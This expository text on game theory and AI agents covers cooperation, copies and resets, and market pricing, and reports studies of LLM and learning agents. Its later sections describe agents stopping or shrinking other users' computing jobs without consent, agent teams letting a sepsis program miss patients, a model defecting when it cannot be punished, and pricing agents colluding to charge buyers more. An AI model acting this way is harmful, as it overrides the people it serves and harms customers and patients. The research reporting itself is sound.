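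Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when the other player may not be one. In Bacharach's version, a team reasoner may cooperate in the standard dilemma even with someone certain to defect, because the pair then gets a total of 5 instead of 2. In Sugden's version, players reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others will too, so nobody knowingly accepts a loss.

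Pat Barclay and Martin Daly, in a commentary published with Colman's article, object that individuals, not groups, make decisions. They argue that if a player tries to maximise the group's payoff, this is evidence of unusual preferences, not of an unusual kind of reasoning. The Hi-Lo game is a good reply, because caring about the group's payoff does not solve it. But team reasoning does change the question from what a self-interested player should do for herself to what she should do if she thinks of herself as part of a group. Gold and Colman accept this limit. They see no promising way to show that self-interest requires a player to identify with a group, and look to morality for a reason.

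Colman and Bacharach proposed an alternative in which people reason individually, choosing as if the other player could anticipate their choice and would best-respond to it. Choosing High then brings 6 and choosing Low brings 3. In an experiment with 100 people, between 78% and 98% made the choice that follows from this reasoning in nine simple games where it gives a stable answer. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, where this reasoning leads to defecting, so strangers do not always cooperate at high rates.

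A company that owns two AI agents can decide what they should do together and program both accordingly, so the agents don't need a reason to identify with each other. When agents have different owners, it is less clear whose interests a payoff table should represent.

### Whose payoffs are in the table

Game theory assumes that a player's payoffs reflect the player's own preferences. For an AI agent that negotiates or sets prices, the payoffs could come from its training signal, its instructions or its owner's profit, among other sources. Developers use rewards to adjust a language model during training, but the deployed model usually receives none while it works. Saying that the agent "maximises its reward" may therefore describe its training but not its current behaviour.

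Suppose a developer's training signal added 2.5 to the payoff for cooperating in the standard dilemma, because the people rating the model's answers liked cooperation. Under that signal, cooperating is worth 5.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, while defecting is still worth 5 and 1. Cooperation is now dominant under the signal, although defection remains dominant in the owner's payoffs. Someone who only sees the agent cooperate can't tell whether it is correctly following the training signal or making mistakes under the owner's payoffs.

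Some economists avoid such questions by inferring preferences from choices, but Colman points out that this makes people maximisers by definition. The method is even less informative for an agent whose choices may change completely when its owner rewrites one line of its instructions.

Best responses and Nash equilibria are defined relative to a particular set of payoffs. Two pricing agents can be in equilibrium under the payoffs set by their training signals even though each owner could earn more by changing its own agent. Such an agent is more like a manager who gets a bonus for each unit sold than like an independent firm.

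### Who is there for the next round

Two grudgers can cooperate in the standard dilemma if a payoff in the next round has at least half the weight of a payoff now. This result assumes that the player who gains from defecting is still there to be punished, and that the victim remembers the defection. But an AI agent may start each conversation with no memory of the last one. Its operator may run thousands of copies at once, or replace it overnight with a new version.

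Suppose that a grudger's operator resets it between rounds with probability f, and that after a reset it cooperates again until someone defects. Let δ be the weight of the next round, as before. With totals multiplied by 1 − δ, steady cooperation is worth 3 and steady defection is worth

5 − 4δ(1 − f)

Cooperation is therefore at least as good only if δ(1 − f) ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and the operator never resets the grudger, this condition easily holds. If the operator resets it half the time, the left side falls to 0.45. Defecting then earns a discounted total of 32, and cooperating earns 30.

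The problem disappears if the owner keeps a record of past conduct that every new copy can read. The owner, who keeps the records and the money, is then in effect the persistent player, so the folk theorem applies better to owners than to individual copies.

Gold and Colman describe models that treat a person as a series of selves at different times. The selves' preferences may conflict, so one person can face problems of coordination and cooperation alone. But a later self usually remembers the earlier one's choices and has to live with the results. Two copies of an AI model may share no memories from after they began to run separately, and what happens to one need not affect the other.

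### Minds that others can copy

In most games, players can't read each other's thoughts and have to infer them from behaviour. With an AI agent, how much a player has to infer depends on their access to the model. Whoever holds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can run it in the same situation as often as they like. They can also read any reasoning it writes out, although this may be incomplete and the weights are hard to interpret. A rival who rents the same base model can run some of the same tests, but the model may act differently under different instructions.

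Suppose the fugitive in the bridge game asks a language model which bridge to take, and its settings make it always give the same answer to the same question. If the pursuer can ask the same model the same question, she will always wait at the bridge he takes, and his chance of survival falls from 59.5% to zero. She can actually anticipate his choice, whereas Colman and Bacharach's players only imagine that someone can anticipate theirs. To restore his chance of survival, he needs a random number that she can't reproduce.

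Copying also changes what a player can learn about an opponent. A player facing a person who holds a grudge cannot go back and try a different first move. This is why Alice, in Loftin and Oliehoek's example, could guarantee only 1.5 on average when Bob might be either of two types. If she had copies of Bob, she could play A against one and B against another, then start with the better move against the original and earn 2. She could also measure her policy regret directly by running the game again with a different policy. However, competitors will seldom offer copies of themselves.

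### Many copies and one large player

A wheat grower in a competitive market can take the price as given because her own decision hardly affects it. But if the same model gives thousands of growers the same planting advice, that advice moves the price.

The German guessing contest gives an idea of the size of this effect. One extra entrant who knew that the other readers averaged 22.08 would choose 14.7. But suppose a model chooses for a share s of all the entrants. Its number x affects the average, so to be exactly right it has to satisfy

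x = ⅔ [s x + (1 − s) × 22.08]

| Share of entrants using the model | Correct number |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 14.7 |
| 50% | 11.0 |
| 90% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 0 |

When the model has few users, it can treat the target as fixed. When everyone uses it, the correct answer is the game's equilibrium, because the model is then playing only against itself. If half of the entrants used it and it told them to choose 14.7 without accounting for its own influence, the target would fall to about 12.3 and they would all miss.

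Copies that act together don't necessarily earn more. If three independent firms play the output game, each produces 3 and earns 9. If two of them instead use copies of one agent that maximises their joint profit, the market works as if it had only two firms. The pair produces 4 in total and earns 16, or 8 for each firm, which is less than they would have earned with independent agents. The outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16. But if all three firms use copies, they can hold total output to 6 and earn 12 each, at their customers' expense.

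When firms' agents share a model, a market may have far fewer independent decision-makers than firms. Results that depend on many small choosers, such as price-taking under perfect competition, are therefore most at risk of failing.

### Reputation, law and conscience

People who play a one-shot game in an experiment have spent their lives playing repeated ones. Barclay and Daly argue that people can rarely be certain they will never meet someone again, so evolution or learning may have made cooperation feel rewarding in itself, even in a laboratory. Gregory Berns, in another commentary on Colman's article, describes a brain-imaging study in which 36 women played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Activity in a region associated with reward was most strongly linked to mutual cooperation and was much weaker when the partner was a computer. Experiments also show that people will pay to punish others.

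A developer can train a model to keep promises or refuse to commit fraud, and this may have some of the same effects as a conscience. But the developer can also change that behavior in the next version. Courts can fine an agent's owner, but a fine affects the agent's choices only if the owner or developer makes it do so.

Suppose the second mover in the standard prisoner's dilemma has signed a contract with a penalty large enough to make her cooperate, but she lets an agent move for her, and its instructions include the payoffs but not the penalty. If the first player cooperates, the agent compares 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating and defects, and she pays the penalty. A first player who knows about those instructions will not cooperate. The contract supports cooperation only if she includes the penalty in the agent's objective and can show the first player that she has done so.

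The cooperation rates that Gächter and colleagues measured are weak evidence about AI agents, even when the agents face the same payoffs. The participants brought feelings and habits from outside the game, and an agent may have different ones or none.

### What still applies

Much of game theory does not depend on human psychology. Colman notes that populations of insects, plants and computer programs can evolve to equilibrium without rational thought. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is an inherited type and its payoff is the number of offspring it leaves. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses it. Every such strategy is a Nash equilibrium, although some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. If owners copy the agents that earn the most and drop the rest, a similar process could lead agents to an equilibrium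 even if none of them maximises anything.

The theorems about no-regret learners and the leaders who steer them are about algorithms, so they apply to any agent that meets their conditions. Software can meet some of the theory's requirements better than people can. For example, a program can calculate the fugitive's odds exactly and use a random number generator to choose the cobra bridge with probability 45/121, which few people could do in their heads.

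Language models may also share some human strategic habits, because they learn from human writing, which includes stories of betrayal, arguments about fairness and many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The evidence so far is mixed. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested in 2026 often reasoned like Hofstadter, but most never cooperated with a player they were told was completely unlike them. In each of Gächter and colleagues' games, more than a quarter of the people cooperated with a stranger. This comparison is loose because people may assume that a stranger is at least somewhat like them.

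Training can also override whatever a model has picked up from human writing. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' 2025 experiments, for example, the naive learners ended up defecting against each other in the repeated dilemma.

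## What AI agents do in groups and markets

Off-the-shelf language models differ widely in how they play the same game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including ten rounds of the standard dilemma. In the dilemma and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The models played much more alike in games of pure coordination or competition.

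### Reacting and adapting

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated just after its opponent had cooperated and just after its opponent had defected. The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
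| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, when nobody could punish it. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which rewards an opponent for defecting.

Claude and Gemini clearly react to their opponents, but this doesn't show that they adapt, because the copying machine also reacts and its rule never changes. An agent that adapts would change its rule once it worked out what kind of opponent it faced, for example by starting to defect against one that always cooperates. Affonso's rates pool rounds against every kind of opponent, so they can't show whether Claude or Gemini does this.

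In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a single opponent, a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Permanent defection is the best response to this program, so GPT-4 may have understood its opponent or may just have followed the grudger's rule of never forgiving a defection. When the researchers told it in advance exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

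GPT-4 did worse in a game where two players want to make the same choice but each prefer a different option. Its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, and GPT-4 failed to follow the pattern. It could predict the partner's moves when asked, but it did not reliably choose the best response to its prediction. It coordinated better when it had to state a prediction before choosing.

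Studies of newer models differ on whether they adapt. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a small reasoning model from DeepSeek plays the repeated dilemma without being told the opponent's strategy. In one game, its probability of defecting jumped as soon as its written reasoning correctly concluded that the opponent always cooperates. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models reason to a fixed depth and do not update their beliefs during a game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's theoretical approach to argue that reasoning models can update their beliefs and learn to best-respond well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium. Its experiments match each model with a copy of itself, so they are weak evidence about how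 models play against unfamiliar opponents.

Wording and model version can matter as much as the opponent. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to cooperate more in the repeated dilemma when the prompt was in French than when it was in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading an agent's model may therefore change its strategy even if its instructions stay the same. The figures for individual frontier models are rough, because each model played a game only once against each scripted opponent.

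### One agent for everyone, or one each

People who share a resource can let one agent manage it for everyone, or each send their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios with up to five models. The separate agents could message each other. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers want their changes merged before a release deadline. In a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it gives the percentage of urgent patients seen in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

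| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

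One possible reason is the kind of selfish choice found in a standard traffic example. Two roads lead to a city. One always takes an hour, and the other takes as many hours as the share of drivers on it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so drivers who care only about their own journeys all take it, and everyone needs an hour. If x is the share of drivers on the second road, the average journey in hours is

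(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

The average travel time is lowest when half the drivers take each road. Those on the slow road then need 60 minutes and those on the fast road need 30, for an average of 45. But a driver on the slow road could save almost 30 minutes by switching, while delaying each driver on the fast road only slightly, so the even split does not last if everyone chooses alone. A single agent serving all the drivers could keep the split and rotate who takes the slow road.

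Paliskara and colleagues did not test for this mechanism, and many of the failures they found were more basic. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in runs with such interference.

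The personal assistants often acted before reading their messages. The user's request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. The group followed the request in 56% to 68% of runs where the agent had seen it, and in 19% to 36% where the agent had not. When the researchers reran the failed Opus 5 runs, 73% succeeded with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block.

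At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another (81.0% against 69.5% in matched runs), although they still shared patient notes. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised their success to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the computing-budget task, groups of four and eight outperformed the single agent after gaining a leader who ranked jobs by value. A single agent sees every request in one place, so the gaps in the table reflect lost information and missing leadership as well as any conflict of interest.

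Agents can also get in each other's way because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average with no extra input, 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number. For Gemini, the averages were 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25. Different numbers helped by spreading requests better within each group, although across all groups taken together, the most popular option drew about the same share of requests whether the numbers were the same or different. Much like the fugitive's dice, the different numbers let identical reasoners make different choices. Haiku agents, however, chose the same option in every condition.

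### Teams with a common goal

A group of agents can behave worse than one agent even if they all work for the same owner. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445, so the program could not meet both targets, and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

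The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would do on another.

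Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer worked on its own module, and teams less often than single agents tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients or tried to fix it. Staying within an assigned task is usually sensible, but here it meant that nobody was responsible for the patients. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours, so they account for about 84% of it.

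That figure is tentative because another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped two models somewhat with sepsis. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Having a lead made the team more likely to test the program and fix it. The specification did not have this effect, but it seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own modules. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' models may respond differently.

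### How two sellers can reach a high price

In markets, AI agents can benefit their owners by harming outsiders. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learners set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The sellers did not communicate, and each learned only from its own profit, but they consistently came to charge more than the competitive price.

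In the standard version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's sales, with demand scaled up by 100, are

100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / [e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who may buy nothing. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, they would earn:

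| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the sellers cooperate by charging the high price. When both move from the low price to the high one, together they gain about 23 a round, while buyers lose about 39 in consumer surplus. Some of the buyers' loss becomes profit, and the rest goes to no one because people buy about 23% less.

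Independent learners can end up at the high price in at least two ways. One is by learning to punish price cuts. Calvano's Q-learners had both prices from the previous round as input, so a table could come to contain a rule like "charge less after the rival has cut its price". If both tables contain such a rule, a price cut brings a profit of 36.8 once and then lower profits for a while, and a learner that gives weight to future profits will avoid it.

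Prices can also stay high because the sellers stop learning too soon. Suppose neither seller remembers past prices, and both happened to try the low price at the same times. Each has recorded earning 22.3 at the low price and 33.7 at the high one. Both figures are accurate, but neither seller has seen the 36.8 it could earn by cutting its price alone, so both choose the high price. Even if one seller then tries a cut, it may not learn enough from the result. A Q-learner that moves its estimate 15% of the way towards each new result would raise its value for the low price only from 22.3 to 24.5, so it would go back to the high price. Once both sellers stop experimenting, the price stays high without any threat of retaliation.

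### Punishment or a failure to learn

Calvano and colleagues concluded that their sellers had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. High prices appeared again, and so did the response to a cut, which made a one-round cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched off learning and ran further tests:

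- When they forced a seller to *raise* its price, the rival usually responded with a price cut as well, a pattern that Epivent and Lambin had reported earlier.
- They matched the sellers with a grudger that started at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each partner, allowing for all its reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the seller was earning.
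- They paired sellers that had trained separately. On a scale where the competitive price is 0 and the monopoly price is 1, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

A response to price rises doesn't rule out punishment, since a grudger-like rule could treat any departure from the usual price as an offence. The 17.5% gain from the best plan is harder to reconcile with punishment. If the threat of retaliation kept prices high, no plan should be much more profitable than keeping to them. But finding that plan takes exact knowledge of the partner's table, and the calculation assumes that the partner never learns again. Together, these points suggest that retaliation deters simple price cuts, while sellers don't try more elaborate ones because they have stopped exploring. Training five pairs until they met Calvano's stopping rule reduced the gain from the best plan to 10.4%.

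The effect of the number of available prices also supports the failure-to-learn account. With the same amount of training, sellers averaged 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale when they could choose among 15 prices and 0.23 when they could choose among 200. With more prices, sellers leave more situations barely explored, so they coordinate less. Both accounts can be right, in different markets. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can hold high prices without punishment under some conditions, and that they behave much like grudgers under others.

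Maximising long-run reward does not guarantee high prices either. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets all the buyers. Most standard learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost, including PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that optimises total reward over time. An exception was UCB, which favours options it has tried less and kept prices close to the highest allowed when two sellers used it.

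### Sellers that use language models

Q-learners need a long training period before they price well, so firms have reason to prefer a model that can start at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in the market described above. They instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or giving it a formula for demand. In each of 300 rounds, it received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for the next round, and chose a price.

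The sellers soon charged more than the equilibrium price. Their prices also depended on a few words in the instructions. One version repeated that the seller should protect its profits, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second version. They were higher under the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's, although GPT-4 could predict under both versions that a lower price would sell more. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version, prices averaged 1.79.

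To find the reason, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced GPT-4's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. So written concerns about a price war affect what the model charges, whether or not its notes fully explain its choices.

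It is less clear that such a price war would have followed. Under the first instructions, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, a seller lowered its own by only about 0.01 on average in the next round. That seems far too little to make undercutting unprofitable, though an average over mostly small price changes might hide a stronger response to large cuts. These sellers may be avoiding a punishment that would never come, much as dogmatic priors keep some ideal learners from experimenting.

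*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) also reports that language-model firms divided markets between them when choosing how much of several goods to produce. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), even copies of a small open model with no training in the game priced above the equilibrium. But high prices depend heavily on the set-up. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, sellers that chose a price every round after seeing the full price history kept prices high even with identical products. Sellers that saw only a summary of past results, and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds, drove prices down almost to cost. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history mattered more than whether the model chose one price or a set of probabilities.

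In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied which types of seller competed with each other. The sellers were based on DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers made some patient and others short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
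| Two sellers with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in patience or information weakened coordination, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. A regulator who wants lower prices therefore can't assume that every kind of difference among agents will help.

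### What fixed test partners miss

Developers often test an agent against a fixed set of opponents, which makes results easy to compare. Suppose a tester has a grudger and a tit-for-tat agent each play ten rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that plays tit-for-tat. Both agents score 30, 9 and 30, so the test doesn't distinguish them. If the tit-for-tat opponent defects once by accident in round 3, the tit-for-tat agent scores 26 against it, while the grudger scores 17 because both players defect from round 5 on. Any partner that learns by trial and error will make such moves from time to time.

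The tester could add this opponent to the set, but real partners also change in response to the agent they meet. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language-model seller with a Q-learner. Prices were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 8% above when it could keep learning, so a test with the frozen version would have missed most of the harm to buyers.

Fixed or slow partners can also make an agent look stronger than it is. In Bichler and colleagues' study, the sellers that updated every 25 rounds took 71% to 72% of total profits against several standard learners over 2,000 rounds. Markets containing only these learners take 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle, so the opponents were still far from done learning. A language-model seller that chose a price each round took only 29% of profits over 300 rounds against a faster learner that could work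 out what every price would have earned. Bichler and colleagues note that they measured external regret, not policy regret.

A better test would freeze the agent and let a partner learn the best response to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this by calculating the best response. Such a test would expose weaknesses that scripted opponents don't exploit, but it would not show what happens when the agent also keeps learning, or when its partner uses opponent shaping.

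Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different training runs and let them keep learning. The sellers' extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands of rounds. A test that ended after the first thousand rounds would have shown a fairly competitive market.
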